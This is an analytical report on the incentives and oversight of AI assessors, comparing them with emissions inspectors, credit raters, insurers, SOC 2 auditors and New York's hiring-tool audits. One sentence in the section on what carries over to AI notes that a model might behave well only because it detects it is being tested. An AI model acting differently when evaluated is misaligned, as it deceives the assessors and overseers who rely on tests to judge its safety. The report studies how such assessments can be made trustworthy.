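The rise was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors and may already have been lenient. Air pollution rose by about 20% at monitoring stations in markets that gained a competitor. Accidents didn't increase, perhaps because drivers notice bad brakes and have a personal reason to fix them. They have much less reason to fix an exhaust that mainly harms other people.

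A stricter standard doesn't solve the problem if the assessor can still manipulate the result. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its vehicle emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A stricter standard for AI agents could likewise fail few additional agents.

Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area a single vehicle inspection company, chosen by competitive tender, or assigning drivers to particular stations. Either would stop drivers from shopping around for an easy pass. Monopoly has obvious drawbacks, but in Chile, speed was the only measure of service that competition improved, and inspections may have been faster because they were less thorough.

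### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for it, and investors use it for free. The arrangement is similar when an AI supplier pays for an assessment that a hospital uses, and rating agencies have a much longer record than AI assessors.

*Rating shopping* can bias published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a borrower asks three agencies for a preliminary opinion and pays to publish only the most favourable. If each agency is right on average but makes random errors of the same typical size, the published rating will be too favourable by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations of those errors. With two agencies, the bias is about 0.56. An AI supplier could do the same by commissioning several private assessments and showing customers only the best.

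Credit rating agencies depend less on giving favorable opinions when they charge for every opinion in advance. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed to require upfront payment. But a borrower can still hide an unfavorable opinion it has paid for, unless it has to disclose every assessment it commissions, including the ones it abandons.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) is the best-known study of competition between rating agencies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated credit rating when a third agency, Fitch, began to grow. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used those differences to see how the two older agencies responded.

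Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched the market's pricing of the bonds less closely. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was small, companies with a low, "speculative" rating from Standard & Poor's were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a higher, "investment" rating, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was large.

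Becker and Milbourn suggest that this result occurred because competition made reputation less valuable. An agency protects its reputation because it expects future profits, and competition reduces those profits. In the payment condition, competition lowers *L*, so honesty is less often the more profitable choice. Rating shopping probably doesn't explain the result, because the two older agencies rated almost every bond that Fitch rated.

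Later research is mixed on whether competition between agencies inflates ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argue that Fitch may have grown in industries that differed in ways the earlier study hadn't captured. After adjusting for such differences, they found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

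Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the credit ratings the same companies received from an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. The agencies may also use different methods, but that alone wouldn't obviously make the gap grow with the money at stake.

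### What carries over to AI

The incentives are similar, because an AI supplier also wants to pass and can usually choose its assessor. The remedy used in Gujarat is harder to copy because it depended on measuring the same thing twice, though for some AI risks this is possible and even easier than with smoke. If the supplier keeps a copy of the version the assessor tested, a second tester can run it on similar calls. The agent's answers will vary, but large discrepancies will still stand out. If the first assessor reported 5 failures in 1,000 calls and the second found 40, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

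Other AI risks are much harder to re-measure. A model might behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, and a second test could have the same flaw. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in either test. An assessor's opinion that a developer would delay a dangerous release can remain unproven until the developer has to choose. For such risks, a second assessor can mostly check only the first one's work, such as whether it ran the tests it reported and considered contrary evidence. That can expose fraud and carelessness, but not a faulty method applied in good faith.

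Slow feedback also makes reputation a weaker check on assessors. Even a credit rating agency eventually learns which of the companies it rated defaulted, and it rates enough of them to reveal a pattern. An assessor of leading AI models might examine ten in a year, and if none causes a disaster, its record would look the same whether its assessments were excellent or worthless.

Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could shut a plant down. AI assessors often have no agreed failure rate to compare their results with. If no regulator or customer acts on an unfavorable report, a more honest assessor may not make the agent any safer.

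Random assignment also needs many interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Many firms can examine an ordinary supplier's security controls, so random assignment would be practical there. It makes less sense for the most advanced models, because evaluators specialise. Apollo Research mostly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so a random draw could easily pick one with the wrong expertise.

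### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. The money could instead come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, a levy on the industry, or a mixture of these. They don't recommend any of these options yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

A *common pool* is closest to what Duflo and colleagues tested. Suppose 200 suppliers each pay $80,000 a year into a fund, which assigns and pays their assessors. Retesting one supplier in five at half the cost of a full assessment would require another $1.6 million, or 10% more than the $16 million the suppliers pay in. Suppliers would still pay for their own assessments, but they could no longer reward a lenient assessor. The pool's administrator would have great power over assessors, and suppliers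 would have reason to lobby it for low fees and quick tests.

Governments can employ the assessors themselves. Barahona and colleagues cite a study by Hubbard which found that California's state officials failed cars more than twice as often as private garages did. But government inspection can be poor. Gujarat introduced private auditors in 1996 because its High Court thought the state's own inspections had failed. A government laboratory also has to compete with AI companies for staff, and ministers who want AI investment may not welcome a report that delays a product.

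*Philanthropy* lets an evaluator work without fees from developers, and it already supports much of the testing of leading models. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator still needs a developer's cooperation to get access to its next model, so it may soften a criticism to protect that access. Access is therefore part of *V* in the payment condition even when no money changes hands. Donors can also withdraw their money or favour the risks that interest them most.

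*Relying parties* could pay, since they want to know the truth, but each would rather let someone else do it. If a report on a telephone agent costs $80,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of 50 hospitals, it is worth $250,000 in total, but no hospital would buy it alone. The hospitals could share the cost through a purchasing group if enough of them joined and the report didn't leak to the others. Even a relying party doesn't always want bad news. A manager who has just persuaded the hospital to buy an agent may prefer an assessor who confirms that it was a good choice.

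Brundage and colleagues consider insurers the most natural candidates, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for AIUC, which earns money from AI insurance and certification. The argument is sound for losses the insurer would have to pay, but the policy limit caps those losses. Suppose an AI failure has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cause $50 million of damage, and an $80,000 assessment would halve that chance. If the insurer covers the full $50 million, the assessment saves it $250,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. If the policy pays at most $5 million, the assessment saves the insurer only $25,000 and it has no reason to buy it, although society would still benefit.

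### Exclusions and new AI policies

An insurer has no direct financial reason to examine a risk it doesn't cover, and American insurers have been excluding AI from their ordinary policies. Armilla, an AI insurer, wrote in May 2026 that most policies were still "silent" on AI, meaning they didn't mention it. A silent policy might cover an AI failure as it would any other mistake, but the insurer hasn't priced the risk and may dispute the claim.

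Insurers can avoid paying for a kind of loss by adding an exclusion, a clause that removes it from the policy. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, July 2026) described insurers preparing to use exclusions for AI. A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. "Admitted" insurers, which hold a state licence and whose customers usually have some protection if the insurer fails, offered no replacement cover.

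Many of these clauses use wording from ISO, an American company that drafts standard insurance forms and is unrelated to the body behind ISO/IEC 42001. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by September ISO's exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies. That is still a small number in a country with millions of insured businesses, but many companies rely on general liability insurance if they injure an outsider. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) found in November that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a company's services. Most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

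Losing cover gives a company more reason to be careful, because it will have to pay for any damage itself, but it won't change its behaviour if it doesn't know about the exclusion. The exclusion can also hurt victims, since a small supplier without insurance may be unable to compensate a patient. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions that insurers request, and to require explicit AI cover from leading developers that sell to the public sector.

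Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are replacing implied cover with wording that expressly includes AI, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. Armilla sells specialist policies, including liability insurance for companies that use AI and performance warranties for those that sell it. If a warranty pays out when an agent exceeds a promised error rate, the insurer has a strong reason to measure that rate before issuing the warranty.

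Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, argues in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She also says that standard cyber security controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company benefits if insurers think they need new evidence, but the claim about controls is plausible because many AI failures involve no attacker.

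### The record of cyber insurance

Supporters of cyber insurance once argued, as AI insurers do now, that insurers would learn which defences worked, charge careful customers less and so improve security. In a 2021 paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan concluded that this had happened much less than supporters had hoped. Insurers lacked good data on losses, and an insurer that demanded better security could lose customers to a competitor that asked fewer questions. The garages had the same problem, but an insurer eventually pays for its leniency through claims.

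A sharp rise in ransomware claims around 2020 led many insurers to raise prices and require particular defences, such as a second proof of identity when staff log in from outside. Those requirements probably improved some customers' security, but it is hard to say by how much, because companies were also responding to the attacks themselves. Insurers had sold cover on easier terms for several years before they acted. Learning from claims would be too late for AI risks that could cause a disaster the first time they occur.

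Insurers can also make it harder for others to learn from a failure. *Lessons Lost* (2023), by Woods, Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz, drew on 69 interviews with people involved in responding to cyber attacks. Insurers sent much of the investigation work to a few firms, pushed down their fees and appointed lawyers to direct them. The lawyers worried that customers or shareholders who sued the victim could obtain the investigators' findings and use them in court. They therefore often told investigators not to write a formal report or put their recommendations in writing, and they restricted who could see any documents that existed.

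This can be sensible for the company that was attacked and for the insurer that pays its legal costs. But other companies can't learn how the attack succeeded, and even the victim may not get a written list of what to fix. Insurers also lose some of the information they need to work out which defences prevent claims.

The same could happen after an AI failure. If the hospital's agent gave a patient a dangerous dose, the insurer might appoint a lawyer, who would hire investigators and ask them to report by telephone. If they found that the agent's assessor had never run the test that would have caught the error, the assessor's other clients and the hospitals that rely on it might never find out, because there would be no written report. The way an insurer handles claims could therefore make a false pass less likely to be exposed, even if the insurer pays for assessments to get honest ones.

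## Who checks the assessors

An assessor has less reason to pass a bad system if someone is likely to expose the false report and the penalty would be heavy. Five kinds of check can provide this:

| Check | Who acts | What triggers it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A national body such as UKAS | The assessor's application, then regular visits and complaints | Suspension or loss of accreditation |
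| Inspection of files | An official inspector such as the PCAOB | A schedule, with extra attention to risky work | Published criticism, fines, a ban |
| Peer review | Another accounting firm, under the profession's rules | Usually a three-year cycle | A poor grade, retraining, outside review of the firm's work |
| Licensing | A state board of accountancy | A complaint or referral | A fine, suspension or loss of licence |
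| Liability | A court | A lawsuit by someone who relied on the report and lost by it | Damages |

Accreditors, inspectors and peer reviewers check an assessor's work even when nobody has complained. Licensing boards and courts mostly wait for a complaint or a lawsuit, and a hospital that believes a false report has no reason to file either.

Liability could be the heaviest penalty, but many people who rely on a report have no right to sue over it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for negligence, because allowing such suits could expose an auditor to unlimited claims from strangers over one mistake. American states now differ, but many allow these claims only from people the auditor knew would rely on the report. A hospital that received a supplier's SOC 2 report might be able to sue, but its patients almost certainly couldn't.

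Investors have stronger rights under securities law. In *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss investors' claims against KPMG, which had approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed. The ruling, which came more than three years after the failure, lets the case continue but doesn't establish that KPMG did anything wrong.

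### Software between the auditor and the evidence

Many companies preparing for a SOC 2 audit buy compliance software. The software connects to the company's cloud accounts, code store and staff directory, and reads their settings. If a control requires all staff to log in with a second proof of identity, the software checks each account, records the result with a date and files it as evidence. Where it has no connection, someone uploads a screenshot. The software also supplies template policies, and the auditor reviews everything through a dashboard.

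This saves much copying, and an automatic check of every account is better evidence than a sample of 25. But the auditor must check whether the software reads the settings correctly. MNCPA's *2024 Spring PR Prompts* (2024), guidance for peer reviewers in Minnesota, lists the risk that auditors rely too much on these tools without testing them, and traces the warning to a December 2022 alert.

Software vendors also refer customers to auditors, which weakens one of the usual arguments for trusting a large audit firm. An auditor with 300 small clients, each worth $2,000 a year in profit, has little to lose by offending one. If a single vendor referred 240 of the 300, offending that vendor could cost the auditor $480,000 a year. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), published by the AICPA, warns about contracts that give vendors more power over the auditor. Some vendors sell the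 audit and the software as one package and set the audit fee. Others impose deadlines, forbid the auditor to disparage them, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. According to the article, an auditor who can't reduce a significant threat of this kind to an acceptable level should decline the work.

### What DeepDelver alleged

Delve, founded in 2023, sells compliance software, and its customers include several AI start-ups. In late December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed a few hundred Delve customers, claiming that a Delve spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026 an anonymous customer published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), which analyses the documents and was written with people from other customers.

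The documents included 494 SOC 2 reports. According to DeepDelver, 493 of them contained the same sentence about endpoint security in the section where each company describes its own systems. There were 259 Type 2 reports, which cover how controls worked over a period. All 259 listed the same tests and results, including a sentence with the same missing word. Every one stated that the auditor couldn't test how the company deletes departing customers' data, because no customer had left.

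DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable conclusion, even though the companies hadn't yet supplied a signature or a description of themselves. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions and the audit firms signed them without checking. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and recorded employees as having done security training when they had done none.

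Shared wording in the companies' descriptions is weak evidence, since small software companies often use the same cloud services and controls, but the identical results are much harder to explain. Even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7%. At 90% each, it would be about one in 700 billion.

But Delve says the documents were drafts. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether the auditors ran the tests and replaced the standard results with their own. DeepDelver's testimony about using the product is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to DeepDelver's own company, which adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, used them to answer customers' security questions, and kept quiet about it.

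### What Delve answered

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the main allegations. The company said that it collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for the customer to edit, and that licensed auditors, not Delve, then test the controls and issue the final report. It said customers could bring their own auditor, similar wording was to be expected because companies adopt standard sets of controls, and its minutes and policies were only starting points for customers to revise.

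This explains the repeated descriptions, but not why a draft would contain test results before anyone had tested, unless the auditors supplied those results as placeholders and later replaced them. Delve said that auditors provided its templates, but it didn't say that they had replaced the results.

A second statement in early April, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more apologetic. Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free repeat audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". The statement doesn't explain what that automation had done. Kaushik also accused an attacker of buying the product under false pretences to steal data, and called some of the published claims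 fabricated.

Someone may well have obtained the documents dishonestly, but that doesn't affect whether the reports were true. Kaushik also confirmed that the stolen file was genuine by describing it as "our audit tracking spreadsheet".

### What has happened since

The fastest penalty came from Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had invested in Delve. Hills, writing for the news site Villpress, reports that Y Combinator asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Infinity Compliance dates Delve's confirmation of the split to 4 April, about two weeks after the allegations appeared. Y Combinator can end a relationship on suspicion, without proving that any report was false.

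The AICPA, an accounting body, says in a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. If it finds that auditors broke professional standards, skipped peer review or had no licence, it will act against those who are members, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state boards. Its powers cover accountants, so neither measure would apply to a software company.

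Delve also faces a lawsuit over a March 2026 data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models. Mercor lost contractors' personal data in the breach, which its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) traces to malware that an intruder had inserted into LiteLLM, a widely used piece of software. BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, had been a Delve customer. According to an article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, one of the suits against Mercor also names BerriAI and Delve as defendants. The article describes Delve as having certified BerriAI's compliance, but Delve says only auditors certify compliance.

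The plaintiffs would find it hard to make Delve pay. They would need to show that BerriAI's report was unsound, that a proper audit would have led BerriAI to fix the weakness the intruder used, and that the fix would have protected Mercor. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists two suits filed on 1 April that name only Mercor as a defendant, and the plaintiffs in those suits need to prove much less.

None of these steps amounts to a finding. The investor's decision, the professional notice and the complaint all rest on allegations that Delve disputes.

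### Accountants reviewing accountants

Peer review is the main routine check on SOC 2 auditors. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires firms in its programme to have a review every three years. The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, just as an audited company pays its auditor.

Small and new firms can go unreviewed for some time. New York's 2009 law covered only firms with at least three accountants until legislators removed the exemption in 2017 (New York State Education Department, 2026). Pearlman writes in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signed 500 reports a year could therefore issue 750 before its first review. Pearlman, whose employer sells supplier risk analysis, adds that the people behind a firm could start another one and get another 18 months before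 a review was due.

Reviewers who read only one SOC 2 file could not tell that it was a copy. The AICPA changed its advice in May 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that reviewers should ask how a firm uses compliance software and whether it finishes audits implausibly fast. If something looks wrong, they should compare several files, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will likely judge the work "nonconforming", and the firm may have to revise its procedures or pay an outsider to check finished audits. AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews that involve SOC 2 work from 1 June.

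These changes would help catch the kind of copying that DeepDelver alleges. An auditor could still evade them by varying the text, which AI makes easy, so reviewers also need to trace some results back to the original evidence.

The penalties can be light. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes an AICPA settlement with an accountant accused of gathering too little evidence when auditing an employee benefit plan. The accountant, who neither admitted nor denied the allegations, received an admonishment and had to complete 21.5 hours of training, among other conditions. State boards can take away a licence, but they depend heavily on complaints and referrals. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of "fast and easy" threaten SOC credibility* (2026) urged accountants to report substandard SOC 2 firms to their state boards in February, a month before DeepDelver's post.

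### An inspector the auditor doesn't choose

Audits of listed American companies get a tougher check. The PCAOB, the inspectorate that Congress created after Enron, examines the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It chooses which files to examine and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, so an audit firm can't choose a more lenient inspector. SOC 2 reports are outside its remit, which is part of why Oliver asks, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, who is watching that market.

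The inspectors count an audit as seriously deficient if the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They found this in 40% of the audits they examined in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate at the Big Four's American firms was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The Journal of Accountancy reports another significant fall in 2025.

A deficient audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also picks many audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate how common deficiencies are. Even so, the rates are striking for a mature profession with detailed standards, licensing and the threat of lawsuits. Nobody has a comparable figure for SOC 2 or AI assurance.

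Inspection seems to improve audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those with clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with auditors in countries that allowed inspection, and found that those open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses and warned that a client might fail. The countries also differed in other ways, but the results are what one would expect if auditors work harder when their files may be inspected.

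Finding bad work doesn't help much if the penalty is slow. Oliver cites the audit firm BF Borgers, which faced minimal consequences for years even though the PCAOB found deficiencies in 29 of 30 audits. In 2024 the American securities regulator accused the firm of fabricating audit documents for more than 1,500 filings, fined it $12 million and permanently banned it from auditing listed companies.

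### The certifier and the breast implants

Accreditation and official approval failed in a different way with breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that its government had approved for the task, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997.

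TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It never tested an implant or examined the company's purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. PIP's founder admitted that staff hid the evidence before inspections. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010.

PIP went bankrupt, so the women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. A French court held the certifier liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that the certifier had been negligent. In *Schmitt*, a German patient's case, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to do whatever was necessary once they had evidence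 that a product might break the rules. Schmitt then lost in the German courts.

TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to examine the quality system, not the gel. A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 could argue much the same if a supplier showed it careful records but ran a different AI agent for customers. Current European medical device rules require certifiers to visit unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. A similar rule for AI would let an assessor call the hospital's live agent without warning the supplier.

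### Testing the testers

Shops that take payment cards online must follow the card industry's security standard, and many need regular scans by a company that the industry's council has approved. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop in which they could switch 35 security flaws on and off, and ordered scans from six providers. None of the providers fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and shops with serious flaws could get certificates. The researchers then wrote their own simple scanner, checked 1,203 real shopping sites, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have prevented certification.

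The 86% figure doesn't measure how many certificates were wrong, because the researchers couldn't confirm that every site had one. The test shop is better evidence, because the researchers knew its flaws in advance. An accreditor could check AI assessors the same way, by giving them an agent with planted faults and changing the faults each time so that assessors couldn't prepare.

A regulator can also hold an assessor to its own promises. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, brought a case against TRUSTe, a company that issued privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked certified sites every year. The Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its methods.

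In its case against TRUSTe, the Federal Trade Commission didn't have to show that any certified site had misused data, which makes this a practical approach for AI certifiers too. If an AI certifier advertises quarterly tests and doesn't run them, its records will show it. But TRUSTe paid less than $200 for each review it missed, while it charged large sites up to $7,999 a year for a seal. A certifier can also avoid this kind of case by promising very little.

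### Accrediting AI assessors

National bodies have begun accrediting one kind of AI assessor, certifiers of management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. A certifier could meet all of these requirements without being able to test how a model behaves. The owner of the AIUC-1 standard authorizes the auditors who assess against it, and specialist evaluators do not need authorization from anyone.

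In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to check AI assurance: certifying or registering individual assessors, as some professions do; certifying particular processes, such as a test for bias; and accrediting firms. It decided to start with individual assessors rather than firms.

It judged the market too immature for certified processes or broad accreditation. AI assurance firms offer such different services that a single set of requirements would be hard to write, and few technical standards exist to judge them by. Certifying processes could also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost has kept many firms away.

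The government acknowledges in the roadmap that professional standards also have gaps. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no clear route into AI auditing, and firms relied on training their own staff. The government therefore ruled out an immediate regulator for the profession. It promised a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need from their clients. A separate £11 million fund for new assurance methods was due to open in spring 2026.

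Even if the consortium kept to that timetable, it would have produced only groundwork by late 2026. The roadmap sets no date for a register, and a voluntary code doesn't bind assessors who haven't signed it. SOC 2 also suggests that relying on qualifications is risky. Only licensed accounting firms may issue SOC 2 reports, but if DeepDelver is right, licensing did little without someone comparing the files.

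The main objection to accrediting AI assessors early is that it would lock in immature methods. Suppose an accreditor approves laboratories that run a fixed set of 2,000 prompts. Suppliers would train their agents to pass those prompts, laboratories would have no reason to develop better ones, and buyers would trust the result because it carries an official mark. The roadmap warns that certifying processes now may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Accreditation also favours large firms. If it costs $60,000 a year, it adds $60 to each assessment at a firm that does 1,000 a year, but $6,000 at a specialist that does ten.

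Supporters can reply that much of an assessor's conduct doesn't depend on the method. An accreditor can check today whether an assessor ran the tests it reported, kept the agent's answers, disclosed earlier failed attempts and stayed out of the design work, while leaving the choice of tests open. This seems right, and it would catch both invented results and skipped reviews. It wouldn't reveal an honest assessor whose tests miss the dangerous failures, so the objection still applies in that case. Planting faults for assessors to find would help, at least with faults that accreditors know how to plant.

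Some researchers want a permanent "auditor of auditors". *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) draws on the PCAOB to argue for a board that would oversee algorithm auditors, and some pending bills would have governments license AI assessors. Such a board could pick finished assessments at random, read the files and rerun some of the tests on a stored copy of the system. If assessors carried out 1,000 assessments a year at $80,000 each, inspecting 5% of them at $20,000 apiece would cost $1 million, a little over 1% of what suppliers spend on assessments. An assessor that falsified ten reports in a year would have a 40% chance of having at least one of them inspected.

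The board would have to keep its selections secret, which has proved difficult even for the PCAOB. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of upcoming inspections to revise its audit files beforehand.

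## What happens when the law requires an AI audit

Few companies that use AI pay for an outside assessment unless they are under pressure to do so. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* identifies regulation, liability and market expectations as sources of that pressure. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* attributes the low demand partly to unclear regulatory expectations and limited awareness. It also reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. Without that monitoring, a hospital may not notice that a new model has made its telephone agent worse.

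Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as assessors get better, but assessors need paying clients before they can get better. It doesn't expect insurers to solve this soon, because AI insurance depends on many of the same missing pieces and mainly deals with legal liability. A law could create clients by making assessment compulsory, but those clients might need a report without caring about its findings.

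New York City has the longest experience with legally required AI audits. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### The impact ratio

The law applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these duties.

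The auditor compares how applicants fare by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Suppose a hospital's software for screening nursing applicants shortlists 200 of 400 white applicants (50%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 45/50, or 0.9. That is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

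If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large difference in who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the hospital interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the law's metrics for failing to reflect how employers use the tools.

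Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The hospital could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although it might then face a discrimination case under other laws. The city relied on publicity instead, hoping that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, pushing employers to choose better tools.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two hospitals could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, because the other could say its managers give more weight to experience. An applicant can't check this claim and has no formal way to challenge it.

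Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Some said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Civil society advocates, including some of the study's researchers, had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to exempt themselves.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

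The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided its software was exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty *null compliance*. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed some behaviour without producing an audit.

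### What the published audits were worth

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine ratios that low out of 386. The results are compatible because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

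The audits revealed some disparities, but many of the figures were unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose another 40 of the hospital's applicants didn't state their race. If all 40 were Black and the software rejected them all, it would have shortlisted 45 of 140 Black applicants, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.64. If it shortlisted all 40 instead, Black applicants would have a higher selection rate than white applicants.

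Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Because the scores were random, these audits could show bias only by chance, however biased the software was. The rules also let employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a hospital's published audit could include few of its own applicants, or none.

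Employers choose their own auditors, and the law's only real test of independence is that the auditor has no financial stake in the employer or the tool. Groves and colleagues found that practitioners disagreed about what else independence required. Some refused to give advice, while others helped clients prepare or suggested fixes. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick data "that would give stellar results". Honest auditors also struggled to get data from vendors, because the law imposes duties only on employers. One client had no record of applicants' gender and assumed that half were women.

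Outsiders could find many of these faults because the law makes employers publish figures for each group. Gerchick and colleagues noticed, for example, that several employers' reports seemed to repeat results from the same analysis. Researchers can't normally make such comparisons with confidential SOC 2 reports. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, however, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The team spent hundreds of hours finding and preparing the documents. It recommends that employers submit every audit to the regulator in a standard format and keep old audits online.

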